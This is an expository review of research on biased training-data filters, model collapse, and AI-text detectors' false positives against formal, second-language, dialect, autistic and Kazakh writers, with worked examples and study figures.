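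Suppose a minority writes 10% of the text. In each round, the filter drops 20% of the minority's text and 2% of everyone else's, and the new text has the same mix as the text that survived. The ratio of minority text to other text is multiplied by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, every round. The minority's share falls to 8.3% after one round, about 4% after five and 1.4% after ten. This can happen without anyone intending it, and someone reading the log of any one round would see only that the filter was somewhat stricter with one group.

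The example keeps the drop rates constant. If the filter flags text because it is rare, each round makes the minority rarer and the next round harsher, so the decline would speed up. On the other hand, the example assumes that new text copies the surviving mix. That fits language models better than people, who do not stop writing in their dialect because a filter removed some of their posts.

Labels offer protection only if the detector did not choose which items were labeled. Shekhar and colleagues describe how analysts often check the items that an anomaly detector has flagged and then use them to train a classifier. If the detector flagged too many people from one group, the training examples overrepresent that group's wrongdoing even when every label is correct, and the classifier may direct still more attention to that group.

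There is evidence that real filters treat groups unequally. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 automated filters of the kind that developers use to clean training data for language models. Thirteen were more likely to remove texts in African American English than texts in the variety of English associated with white Americans. The researchers also searched existing collections with a program that recognises African American English. It identified the dialect in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and in 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, which strictly favours educational pages.

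These figures depend on that program's ability to recognise the dialect, which is often poor. Native speakers checked texts from another collection, C4, that the program had rated at least 80% likely to contain African American English, and found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of them. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of musicians, so the filters may have been reacting partly to junk text. The study measured only one pass through each filter, so it supports the unequal drop rates in the example but not the decline over several rounds.

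Some filters even use machine text as an example of good writing. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a large collection of web text for training language models. Developers trained one of the classifiers that select its documents using a mix of machine text and documents that a language model had rated as educational as examples of high quality. A filter like this could favour machine text however little of it there was on the web, because its developers defined machine text as normal.

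### Model collapse

Researchers have studied a similar loop in language models, which Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse in a 2024 *Nature* paper. As Drayson and colleagues summarise it, a model that repeatedly trains on the output of earlier models first loses the rare parts of the original data, and eventually produces output with very little variety.

Rare patterns can disappear even without a filter. If a pattern appears in one of every 1,000 texts, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained on that sample cannot learn the pattern, so the pattern will be missing from the next sample too. Common patterns almost never disappear this way. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the mathematical version, in which each generation fits a normal distribution to a finite sample from the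 previous one, the new sample replaces the old, and the variance eventually falls to zero.

The main reply is that nobody has to throw the old data away. *Technohybridism* (2026) reports a 2024 finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models avoid collapse if machine text accumulates alongside the human text instead of replacing it. This works because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total, so its errors matter less. In the version with normal distributions, the expected variance settles at sin(c)/c of its original value, where c is π divided by the square root of the number of samples per round. With 200 samples per round, this is about 99%.

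Accumulation may help less when the amount of training data is limited. Drayson and colleagues trained on a sample from the pool, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on everything, and Drayson and colleagues found that adding text from earlier generations made little difference to collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites theoretical work in which training is stable only if each round includes a substantial share of real data.

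In the minority example, fresh human text stops the decline, but the minority's share never returns to 10% as long as the filter is biased. If half of each round's text came from people, with minority writing always making up 10% of that half, and the other half copied the surviving mix, the minority's overall share would settle at about 8.5%. If only a tenth came from people, it would settle just below 4%.

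Qiao and colleagues prove that even if all the data accumulate, variety falls to zero when each round admits only the generated items closest to a fixed target. They also trained image generators using reference sets that covered only part of the real data. On a standard set of small photographs, two of the three established selection methods they tested gave worse images than random selection. They attribute this to filters with a narrow definition of normal, which discard valid but rare items along with the bad ones. The proof assumes that selection always favours items near a single target, which is harsher than most moderation, but it shows that keeping the original data is not enough to preserve variety if a biased filter controls what is added.

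A count of the minority's texts may not show the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator for six rounds on a mix of real pictures and its own output, with random noise added to some of that output. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, the rare group, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share and been replaced by less characteristic pictures. Something similar may be possible with dialects. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers about texts in C4 with features of African American English, and the speakers judged 51% of them unlikely to have come from a native speaker. C4 dates from 2019, before chatbots, so model collapse did not cause this, but the result shows that a count of dialect texts can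 include many imitations.

*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that collapse will do the most harm to communities with little text online or little money to train their own models. This fits the mathematics, since rare patterns disappear first. However, most of the experiments test a closed loop in which models train on model output. *Technohybridism* points out that people and institutions decide which machine text survives in society. Their choices could slow the loss of rare writing or speed it up.

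Developers could also use an AI-text detector to keep human writing in the training data. Drayson and colleagues tested this with two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. After nine rounds of training only on their own output, the models were worse at predicting human text. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29 to between 45 and 59 with decoding strategies that involve chance, and SmolLM2's rose from 13 to between 15 and 24. The team then mixed unlabeled human and machine texts and used a detector to set how often each text appeared in the training data. Each text's weight was (1 − q)^b, where q is the detector's estimated probability that the text is machine-generated and b is a number of at least 1 that corrects for the detector's bias.

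This prevented collapse in every setting they tried, and perplexity was 1.5% to 26% lower than when the models trained on the whole mixture. When human and machine texts were equally common, the models even did better than models trained only on the human texts. Both models were tiny by current standards, and the team fine-tuned existing models instead of training from scratch.

The measurements cover the quality of the models but not whose writing the detector favoured. Suppose the detector gives one human-written essay a 10% probability of being machine text and a plainer human-written essay a 90% probability. With b at 1, the first essay is nine times as likely as the plainer one to enter the training data at each draw, and with b at 2 it is 81 times as likely. If the plainer essay is typical of second-language writers, the next model will be trained on less of their writing.

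## Why do AI-text detectors flag predictable human writing?

Most AI-text detectors treat predictability as evidence of machine authorship, because predictable text is more likely than unusual text to be machine-generated. But people also write predictable text, especially when they write formally, and many detectors don't adjust for that. Some detectors calculate predictability directly. Others learn from labelled examples, and the one researchers have examined most closely also seems to depend heavily on predictability.

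### Scoring a sentence

The simplest detectors run a text through a language model and look up the probability the model gave to each word. The log-likelihood score is the average logarithm of these probabilities, and it carries the same information as perplexity. The log-rank score instead uses each word's rank among the model's predictions. The model's top prediction has rank 1, and a word has rank 100 if 99 other words were more likely. The detector averages the logarithms of the ranks, and a low average suggests machine text.

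*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that colours each word by its rank in a language model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Machine text looks greener because common decoding strategies favour probable words. Human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machine texts did. In a test with 35 students, the colours raised their accuracy at detecting machine text from 54% to 72%.

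Suppose that a language model gives the six words after "Education" in the sentence "Education plays an important role in society" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The sentence's perplexity is then about 2.6. If the writer had put "Education plays an awkward role in farming" instead, with probabilities of 0.001 for "awkward" and 0.002 for "farming" and the others unchanged, the perplexity would be about 15. A detector that flagged text with a perplexity below 10 would flag only the first sentence, even if the same student wrote both. The model predicts the first sentence well because it learned from human writing, in which such sentences are common.

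### The missing comparison

A correct test would measure how much more likely a language model is to produce a text than a person is. This ratio, p(x|machine) / p(x|human), also determines the most accurate threshold. Suppose language models and people are both 1,000 times as likely to produce the sentence about society as the one about farming. The ratio is then the same for both sentences, so a correct test would give them the same result. A log-likelihood score would still make the sentence about society look far more machine-like, because it uses the text's probability under some language model as a stand-in for p(x|machine) and leaves out p(x|human). Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, identifies this missing denominator as the reason such scores flag formal prose.

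Even the correct ratio leaves some errors, because people and language models can produce the same text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the limit. When human and machine texts are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − D)

where D, the total variation distance, is 0 if people and language models produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. For the two bell curves in the earlier threshold example, D is 0.68 and the lowest error rate is 16%. In practice nobody knows p(x|human). As Schnell points out, a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language do not write from one stable distribution.

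Some detectors approximate the missing comparison by using a language model's own predictions as a baseline. An early one, DetectGPT, made around a hundred slightly altered copies of a text and measured whether they were less probable than the original. According to *FIBER* (2026), they often are if the original is machine text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the altered copies with a calculation that was about 340 times faster:

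score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the log probability of the actual text. The program generates many versions of the text, replacing each word with one drawn at random from the model's predictions for that position. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these versions' log probabilities. In tests with four language models, machine texts typically scored about 3 and human texts about 0.

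The baseline changes which words count as evidence. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a model predicting the word after "President" gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. We can assume that 28 other words share the rest equally, and that "part", with a probability of 0.1, is the only alternative to "role" in the sentence about education.

| Word | Log probability | Average for words drawn from the model | Difference |
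|---|---|---|---|
| "role", after "Education plays an important" | −0.11 | −0.33 | 0.22 |
| "Joe", after "President" | −0.99 | −2.24 | 1.25 |

A detector that uses only log probability rates "role" as more machine-like than "Joe" because "role" is more predictable. If the detector subtracts a baseline for how predictable the text is at that point, "role" counts for much less, because nearly any writer would have used it there. A formulaic writer can still get a high score by repeatedly picking the most likely word where several would have worked. Binoculars, the detector that He and Govindan used to count machine-written sites, gets a similar baseline by comparing probabilities from two language models.

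Smirnov measured each score's bias against formal writing using AUROC, which is usually the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. Smirnov compared formal and informal human texts instead, so 50% means no bias and a higher figure means more bias against formal writing. The formal text had the more machine-like score 91% of the time with log-rank, 87% with a score based on GLTR, and 68% with log-likelihood. The figure was only 45% for Binoculars and 33% for Fast-DetectGPT, so neither was biased against formal prose. When Smirnov gradually added the missing baseline to a log-likelihood score, the figure fell from 78% to 51%.

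### What trained detectors learn

Most trained detectors start as a pretrained language model, which already encodes a lot about text. A developer then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on texts labelled as human or machine, without specifying which features to use. For *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) trained a separate detector for each combination of seven language models, four kinds of text and six ways of prompting. The detectors were nearly perfect on text like their training data but much worse on other text.

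Smirnov studied what an AI-text detector uses to classify text from a new language model, mainly by testing a detector built on ELECTRA, a small language model from 2020. Smirnov compared 600 formal essays by native English writers with 90 machine texts generated at high temperature, a setting that makes a language model pick improbable words more often. With length controlled, the detector rated the median essay 99.5% likely to be machine text, and the high-temperature machine text about 10.5%. Low-temperature machine text scored 92% on average, so machine text passes as human only when it is unusually unpredictable.

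Smirnov argues that fine-tuning mostly amplifies something already present in the pretrained model, which represents each text as a list of several hundred numbers. Smirnov took a model that had never been trained to detect anything, averaged its lists for machine texts and for human texts, and calculated the difference between the two averages. Texts further along the direction given by this difference tend to be more predictable. Smirnov calls a text's position along this direction its typicality, meaning how predictable the text is according to the model's internal representation.

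A simple classifier using the model's representation from before fine-tuning reached an AUROC of 0.752 on text from unfamiliar language models, compared with 0.831 for the fully trained detector. About three-quarters of the trained detector's advantage over chance was therefore present before fine-tuning. Smirnov also split the trained detector's signal into two parts. On unfamiliar models, the part along the original direction had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86, while the part added by fine-tuning had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60.

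Smirnov then compared human and machine texts of equal typicality, so the detector could not use typicality to tell them apart. AUROC on text from unfamiliar language models fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Matching the texts on perplexity under an outside language model lowered it only to 0.83, which suggests that perplexity is only a rough guide to what the detector responds to. On New York Times articles, which the detector's training had covered, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even with typicality matched. The detector had evidently learned other signs of machine text, but they worked only on familiar material. Smirnov did not find the same large drop when repeating the analysis with Chinese text and Python code, although the detectors used there also flagged formal Chinese and idiomatic code more often than other human work.

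Smirnov also changed the typicality of texts directly. At a higher sampling temperature, 86 of 100 machine texts that the detector had caught passed as human. Correcting the grammar of essays by second-language writers raised the essays' detector scores by 15 to 21 percentage points, about three times the effect on writing that was already fluent. Similar edits to New York Times text that was already clean had almost no effect, so the gain in typicality probably raised the scores, rather than the editing itself.

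Other research supports parts of this account. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) also found a direction that separates human from machine text in a language model that had not been fine-tuned. Simple classifiers came close to their best performance with fewer than 100 labelled examples, and the directions they learned from different datasets were closely aligned. This is good evidence that the signal exists before fine-tuning, but the shared direction may represent something other than typicality.

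The evidence from individual linguistic features is less consistent. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) tested 284 features on text from 30 language models. Only removing the lexical richness features, which measure how varied a text's vocabulary is, consistently hurt detection of text from unfamiliar model families. That fits Smirnov's account, since varied vocabulary tends to be harder to predict. However, Xia and colleagues found that the features linked to detectors' performance on new text, such as tense or pronoun use, varied by setting, and none explained every case.

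*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), a large study of professional editing, is harder to reconcile with Smirnov's results. It compared documents by second-language writers before and after editing, including 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, when there was little machine text. If editing makes prose more typical, it should raise a trained detector's score. Editing raised the score of one of the three trained detectors by 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the scores of the other two, MAGE and RADAR, by 0.130 and 0.044. Most scores based on predictability rose, including Fast-DetectGPT's. Some of the editors' rewording may have made the text less typical, but the study shows that the same editing can raise one trained detector's score and lower another's.

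Park and colleagues also report false-positive rates near 100% for the simplest scores, but these rates are a poor guide to real use. Their log-likelihood cut-off flags any document with a perplexity below about 148, which includes almost all ordinary prose.

### Can developers remove the bias?

Smirnov argues that a detector of this kind cannot both recognise text from new language models and be fair to formal writers. The argument rests on four premises:

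1. For human text, the detector's score depends only on typicality and rises with it.
2. Formal writing is more typical than informal writing.
3. Machine text and formal human text overlap in typicality.
4. Other features can separate machine text from formal human text when the language model is familiar, but not when it is new.

If a detector uses only typicality, the share of machine text it is set to catch determines its threshold, and the threshold determines how much of each group's writing it flags. The false-positive rate for formal writers is at least the detection rate minus D, where D is now the distance between machine text and formal human text in typicality alone. If D is 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of machine text must flag at least 60% of formal human text. Rescaling the scores cannot lower this minimum, so the detector would need another feature, and by the fourth premise,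 other features fail on new language models.

The mathematics proves only that typicality alone is not enough. The evidence that other features fail is experimental, and Smirnov acknowledges that no theorem rules out every alternative.

The premise that only typicality matters is also doubtful. A single direction in the detector's representation reproduced at least 99% of its AUROC on familiar material, but it took three to ten directions on unfamiliar material, where the impossibility is supposed to apply. The premise failed outright for a detector built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, whose decisions were almost unrelated to the typicality direction. That detector flagged 61% of New York Times articles at its default threshold. Raising the threshold reduced this to 16%, and the detector still caught 90% of machine text.

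The overlap between machine text and formal human writing depends on the texts and on what the operator wants to catch. The ELECTRA detector flagged 70% of the formal essays at its default threshold, but only 5.5% when Smirnov set it to catch 90% of machine text of a familiar kind. To catch 90% of texts from new language models, it had to flag 13% of formal human texts within the same domain and 69% of those from other collections. The conflict between catching machine text and sparing formal human writing is therefore most severe when an operator uses a detector on unfamiliar writing to catch text from the latest models.

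Smirnov tried six families of fix, and none lowered the false-positive rate for formal writers without making something else worse. Some preserved detection but still wrongly flagged formal writing. For example, erasing the typicality direction from the representation during training raised the false-positive rate for formal essays by about 11 percentage points. Other fixes severely weakened detection. When a training penalty discouraged scores from tracking predictability, detection of new language models collapsed in detectors built on all three base models. One of these detectors also flagged 98% of the formal essays, up from 40%. The penalty weakened the link between score and predictability overall, but the gap between formal and informal writing remained.

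Smirnov tried another fix, training detectors to rely on features that hold across language models. One detector's false-positive rate fell from 69% to 63% on formal essays but rose from 34% to 77% on New York Times articles. Combining several detectors didn't help either, because they had the same bias.

The pattern also appears in detectors that people already use, though with exceptions. When texts were matched for length, four of six trained detectors flagged formal writing too often. In a wider comparison of 56 detectors, those better at recognising text from new language models were usually less fair to formal writers (rank correlation −0.85). Smirnov left out 20 detectors that were weak on both counts, which would by itself make the trade-off look steeper. No detector qualified as both fair and general, but one would have done so with a slightly lower fairness cut-off. It had an AUROC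 of 0.995 on new language models and a fairness score of 0.4955, against a cut-off of 0.5.

Binoculars, which uses a normalised score, is a bigger problem for the claim because it showed no bias against formal prose. Smirnov argues that such scores are fair because they detect less. At the same false-positive rate, Binoculars caught 16% of text from new language models, while a trained classifier caught 97%. But Quaremba and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 for Binoculars on text from four families of language model, without training it on any of them. On another benchmark, which covers tasks such as summarising, its AUROC was close to chance, at 0.49 to 0.63. The amount of detection an operator gives up for fairness seems to depend heavily on the kind of machine text.

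The only fix Smirnov found was to include formal human writing among the labelled examples. In one test, this cut the false-positive rate for formal essays from 68% to 42% at a setting that still caught 90% of text from new language models. The examples have to cover every group of writers the detector will be used on. Adding only essays by second-language writers raised the rate for formal native writers from 68% to 72%, and a more aggressive version cut that rate to 14% but raised the rate for second-language writers to 80%.

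This suggests that part of the bias comes from training on too little formal human prose, which a developer with enough data could correct. Commercial developers may already have done so. The three commercial detectors that Graphite tested in 2026 produced few false positives or false negatives on web articles. Web articles differ from student essays, and the developers may have trained on text from the same language models that Graphite used, but the result still makes it unlikely that every detector faces a trade-off as harsh as ELECTRA's.

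### Dialect and second-language writing

According to Smirnov, detectors are most likely to wrongly flag fluent, formal writers, although the common worry is about people who write in a dialect. With the threshold set to catch 90% of familiar machine text, an ELECTRA detector flagged 8.0% of formal essays by native writers and 7.1% of scientific writing, but only about 0.1% of texts in African American English. It flagged an equally low share of texts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and of exam essays by learners of English.

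If the detector responds to typicality, it should flag dialect less often than formal writing. Language models learn mostly from standard written English, so dialect is less predictable to them and looks less like their output. That unpredictability could get dialect writers flagged by a system that looks for unusual text. Formal writers would find it hard to avoid being flagged by the detector, because an essay might have to become less typical than up to 76% of natural human writing before the detector would clear it.

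The low rates for dialect and second-language writing depend on the threshold. At its default threshold, the same kind of detector flagged 46.5% of the Hinglish texts. When Smirnov lowered the threshold to catch 90% of text from new language models, an ELECTRA-based classifier flagged 46% of the learners' essays, though versions built on two other language models flagged 13% or less. An operator who keeps lowering the threshold to catch text from new models could therefore bring back false positives that a higher threshold avoids.

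The African American English texts are also a limited test because they come from transcripts of recorded interviews. A formal essay with some features of the dialect may be much more typical than a transcript of casual speech. The result for learners' essays is even harder to generalise, since audits of other detectors have found very high false-positive rates for second-language writers.

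## Which writers are wrongly flagged as machines, and how often?

Whether a human writer is flagged usually depends more on the detector than on who the writer is, and on the same set of human texts, one detector may flag nobody while another flags everybody. Most detectors audited in English still flag learners of English more often than native speakers, usually by a small margin. The evidence about dialect speakers and autistic writers is thinner and comes mainly from free detectors, some of them old. The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on long English texts, but tests of them rarely break down the results by group of writers.

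### Second-language writers

Much of the concern about second-language writers comes from one small study. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven popular detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, which had especially low perplexity.

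The two groups differed in age, task and schooling as well as first language, so the comparison alone does not show what caused the gap. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) describes a second experiment, which is more informative because it compared versions of the same essays. When ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with word choices closer to a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though a language model had now helped to write them. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their perplexity fell and the detectors flagged more of them.

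This seems to conflict with Smirnov's finding that correcting the grammar of learners' essays raised their detector scores. The results probably differ because a wider vocabulary makes the next word harder to guess, while correct grammar makes it easier.

Researchers and companies have since tried newer detectors on the same essays. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested Plagramme, a commercial multilingual detector, which flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That gap is large, but even the best of the seven detectors tested in 2023 had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to perplexity, so something else about the essays must have triggered the flags.

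GPTZero, which sells a detector of the same name, reports that version 5.0 flagged none of the 91 essays. The company ran this test itself, on essays that developers have been able to study since 2023. The sample is also small. A detector that wrongly flagged 3% of such essays would have about a 6% chance of flagging none in a sample this size.

A detector built for a particular exam can avoid the problem. ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, a graduate school admission exam, developed detectors for ChatGPT-generated GRE essays. They were almost 100% accurate, and its researchers found no bias against non-native speakers. Hao (2026) explains in a later review, *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, why an exam is an easier setting than the open web. The questions are fixed, everyone writes under the same time limit, and the testing organisation has large numbers of genuine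 answers. Its developers can therefore train a detector on essays by the same kinds of people whose work it will later judge. Hao also works for ETS, so the evidence comes from an organisation testing its own product, and we can infer little from it about a general-purpose detector that a teacher uses on homework.

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison of detectors, found something between these extremes. It tested 16 systems on student essays and compared the results by gender, race or ethnicity, economic status and whether the student was still learning English. According to Pindrop, the company where the researchers work, most of the systems flagged English learners' essays more often, but the effect was usually small. The other biases varied between systems, and no system was uniformly fair or unfair. Pindrop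 considers the danger greatest where several attributes combine in one student.

### Czech learners and edited manuscripts

The perplexity explanation does not hold in every language. Al Ali and colleagues used a small language model to measure the perplexity of 450 essays by people learning Czech and 450 essays of similar length by native schoolchildren. On Liang's English essays, the average scores correspond to a perplexity of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones. In Czech, the learners' essays had the higher perplexity, about 32 compared with 24 for the native children's.

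A limited vocabulary lowers the perplexity of learners' writing, while grammar and spelling mistakes raise it, because a language model rarely predicts a misspelt word. Al Ali and colleagues think that the mistakes matter more in Czech because it has so many word endings to get wrong.

None of the three kinds of detector tested showed a consistent bias against Czech learners. The detector Plagramme flagged 2% of a sample of the learners' essays and 1% of those by native-speaking children, a difference that could easily be chance. In a smaller comparison of 29 essays by advanced learners and 29 by native-speaking teenagers, it flagged none of the learners' essays and one of the teenagers'.

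One detector the researchers trained at first appeared heavily biased against learners, flagging 47.6% of their essays and 28.4% of the native children's. But the children's files contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible character that keeps two words on the same line. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 57.6% of the children's essays. An auditor who stopped at the first result would have reported a bias against learners that came from how the files were prepared.

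The kind of text mattered more than the writer's first language. The same detector flagged 66% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A simpler one based on word frequencies flagged 80%, and Plagramme flagged 4%. The two weaker detectors were trained mostly on newspapers, magazines and books, so academic prose differed from their training data.

How often second-language authors are wrongly flagged depends heavily on the detector. Park and colleagues studied professional editing in 135,389 manuscripts by such authors, with a typical length of 950 words. On the unedited versions from 2018 to 2022, Binoculars flagged almost none and three other detectors flagged at most about 2%. MAGE flagged about a fifth, Fast-DetectGPT a quarter, RADAR at least three-quarters, OpenAI's 2019 detector about 93%, and the log-rank score all of them.

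These rates are a poor guide to real use because of the thresholds, and not only for the simplest scores. Park and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every detector. For Fast-DetectGPT, this means flagging any text with a raw score above 0, which is about what an ordinary human text scores. The study also included no native writers, so it cannot measure bias against second-language writers.

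Among manuscripts that paid editors had changed heavily, editing cut the share that MAGE flagged from 25% to 9% but raised the share that Fast-DetectGPT flagged from 25% to 30%. Whether such editing raises or lowers an honest researcher's risk of being wrongly flagged therefore depends on the detector.

Editing also made less difference over time. It lowered MAGE's false-positive rate by an average of 13 percentage points before 2023, but by only 3 from 2023 on. Park and colleagues suggest that polished prose has become more common, which would leave editors less to change. Some of the newer manuscripts may also contain machine text, so some of the later flags may be correct.

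### Dialect and slang

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four free detectors on more than 200,000 pairs of texts, each a human text and a machine-generated version of it. One of the detectors, Desklib, had a recall of 20% on African American English, 26% on Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) and 35% on standard American English. Its recall was 12% on sentences in Generation Z slang and 41% on the same sentences in standard English.

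It is unclear what these percentages measure. Basu and colleagues write that they evaluated the detectors only on human texts, and they treat low recall as a sign that a detector mistakes human writing for machine text. If recall therefore means the share of human texts recognised as human, Desklib recognised 20% of the human texts in African American English and wrongly flagged the other 80%.

But the paper also reports precision, the share of a detector's labels of one kind that are correct. In a test with only human texts, every "human" label would be correct and precision would be 100%. Desklib's precision on African American English was 38%, so the calculation must have included machine texts. In that case, recall could instead be the share of machine texts that Desklib caught. If there were equal numbers of human and machine texts, the share of human texts that it wrongly flagged would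 then be

recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The two readings give very different false-positive rates for Desklib:

| Human texts | If recall refers to human texts | If recall refers to machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 80% | 33% |
| Singlish | 74% | 33% |
| Standard American English | 65% | 12% |
| Generation Z slang | 88% | 63% |
| The same sentences in standard English | 59% | 38% |
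| School essays by English learners | 23% | 2% |
| School essays by other students | 15% | 1% |

Desklib performs worse on dialect, slang and learners' essays under either interpretation. On African American English, Singlish and slang, it was also worse than guessing, because it flagged human texts as machine-generated more often than it flagged the machine imitations. Its labels therefore cannot provide evidence about who wrote such texts.

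The second column is approximate. RADAR, another of the detectors, has a reported precision of 30% and recall of 52% on African American English, which is impossible with equal numbers of human and machine texts. Either the samples were uneven or some of the figures are wrong.

The dialect comparison has other weaknesses. Each variety's texts come from a separate collection, so they may differ in subject and length as well as dialect, and many are tweets or short messages. The slang comparison is better controlled because it pairs sentences with the same meaning, but a single sentence gives a detector very little evidence. Another detector, ZipPy, gave nearly all of the short texts the same label, whoever wrote them.

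Smirnov's near-zero false-positive rate for African American English conflicts with Basu and colleagues' result. The threshold probably explains part of the disagreement, because Basu and colleagues left each detector at its default setting, where Smirnov also found a high false-positive rate for Hinglish. The texts also differ, since Smirnov used interview transcripts and Basu and colleagues used short written posts, on which detectors are generally unreliable.

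The detectors may also respond to different things. A detector that flags predictable text should rarely flag writing in dialect, but Desklib's results suggest that it relies on something other than predictability, at least for short posts. Running both detectors on both collections, with texts of equal length and thresholds set to the same detection rate, would show which explanation matters most. Until someone does this, neither result is a good guide to how detectors in general treat dialect.

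### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics have reported being falsely accused of using AI, and suspect that detectors mistake their style for a machine's. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this by comparing posts from 13 Reddit forums for autistic people with posts from 12 general Reddit forums that have similar personal stories and requests for advice. They kept only one post from each user.

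The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism subreddits and 1.5% of the others. Because the posts from the autism subreddits were shorter and the detector flagged short posts more often, Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on 33,216 posts, all cut to exactly 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7% of the posts from the autism subreddits and 1.2% of the others. After they allowed for other differences between the posts, such as sentence length, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the autism subreddits.

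In absolute terms, the difference is about five posts per thousand. It is too large to be chance in a sample this size, but predictability does not explain it, because the posts from the autism subreddits had slightly higher perplexity on average. Subreddit membership is a rough stand-in for a diagnosis, since some people in the autism subreddits are not autistic and some in the general ones are. This mixing would tend to hide a real difference. But the groups may also differ in age, education or subject, which could create a difference unrelated to autism.

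The study used a single detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2. The same program, possibly in another size, flagged about 93% of the manuscripts that Park and colleagues tested, compared with 1.4% of all the shortened Reddit posts. Both teams used a threshold of 0.5, though they may have run the program differently. The gap between the manuscripts and the posts is far larger than the gap between the two groups of Reddit users, so what a person writes seems to affect this detector's results much more than whether that person is autistic.

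### Kazakh

Detectors trained on English can fail completely in another language. For *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) collected Kazakh passages of about 120 to 320 words from encyclopedias, news sites, other web pages and student work, all from before ChatGPT's release, and ran five widely downloaded free detectors, at their default thresholds, on 1,530 of them. The last column gives the share of text from four of the study's language models that the detectors caught.

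| Detector | All human passages | Student reports and essays | Human excerpts of 50 words | Machine text caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | 81.4% | 70.4% | 14.2% | 52.2% |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 79.6% | 82.0% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 33.3% | 87.6% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 11.8% | 22.7% | 9.9% | 19.6% |
| HC3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The TMR detector flagged a larger share of human passages than of machine ones. The HC3 detector flagged no human passages, but only because it labelled every passage as human. A low false-positive rate therefore means little unless the detector also catches machine text.

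Badly placed thresholds do not fully explain the high rates. Ozaman reset each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on a separate set of human passages in Kazakh, and none of the detectors then caught more than 1.3% of machine text, which is little better than flagging texts at random.

Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a random sample of 52 human passages and found only 33 sound. Most of the others were cut off or garbled, or read like machine translation. The detectors still flagged many of the sound passages, with TMR flagging 28 of the 33 and Fakespot flagging 9.

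Few Kazakh writers have access to a better-tested detector. Ozaman found that GPTZero, Copyleaks, Originality.ai and Pangram did not list Kazakh as a supported language in October 2026. One company that supplies Kazakh universities advertises a detector for the language and claims to have reduced false positives to 1%, but Ozaman did not test it.

### Length and formatting

Even detectors that otherwise work well are less reliable on short texts. Ozaman trained a new detector on Kazakh human and machine text, and it separated the two almost perfectly on full passages. At its default threshold, it wrongly flagged 7.6% of the full human passages. When Ozaman cut human passages to their first 50 words, it wrongly flagged 24.4%.

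The training data was part of the reason. In it, 18.5% of the machine texts had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human texts, so the detector could learn to treat brevity as a sign of machine authorship. Ozaman then added text from two Kazakh language models, one of which usually wrote very short answers. The new detector flagged 82.2% of the 50-word human excerpts as machine-written.

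Shorter text can raise or lower the rate of false flags, depending on the detector. TMR flagged far fewer of the short Kazakh excerpts than of the full passages, while Fakespot flagged far more. An error rate measured on essays therefore does not predict a detector's error rate on comments or messages.

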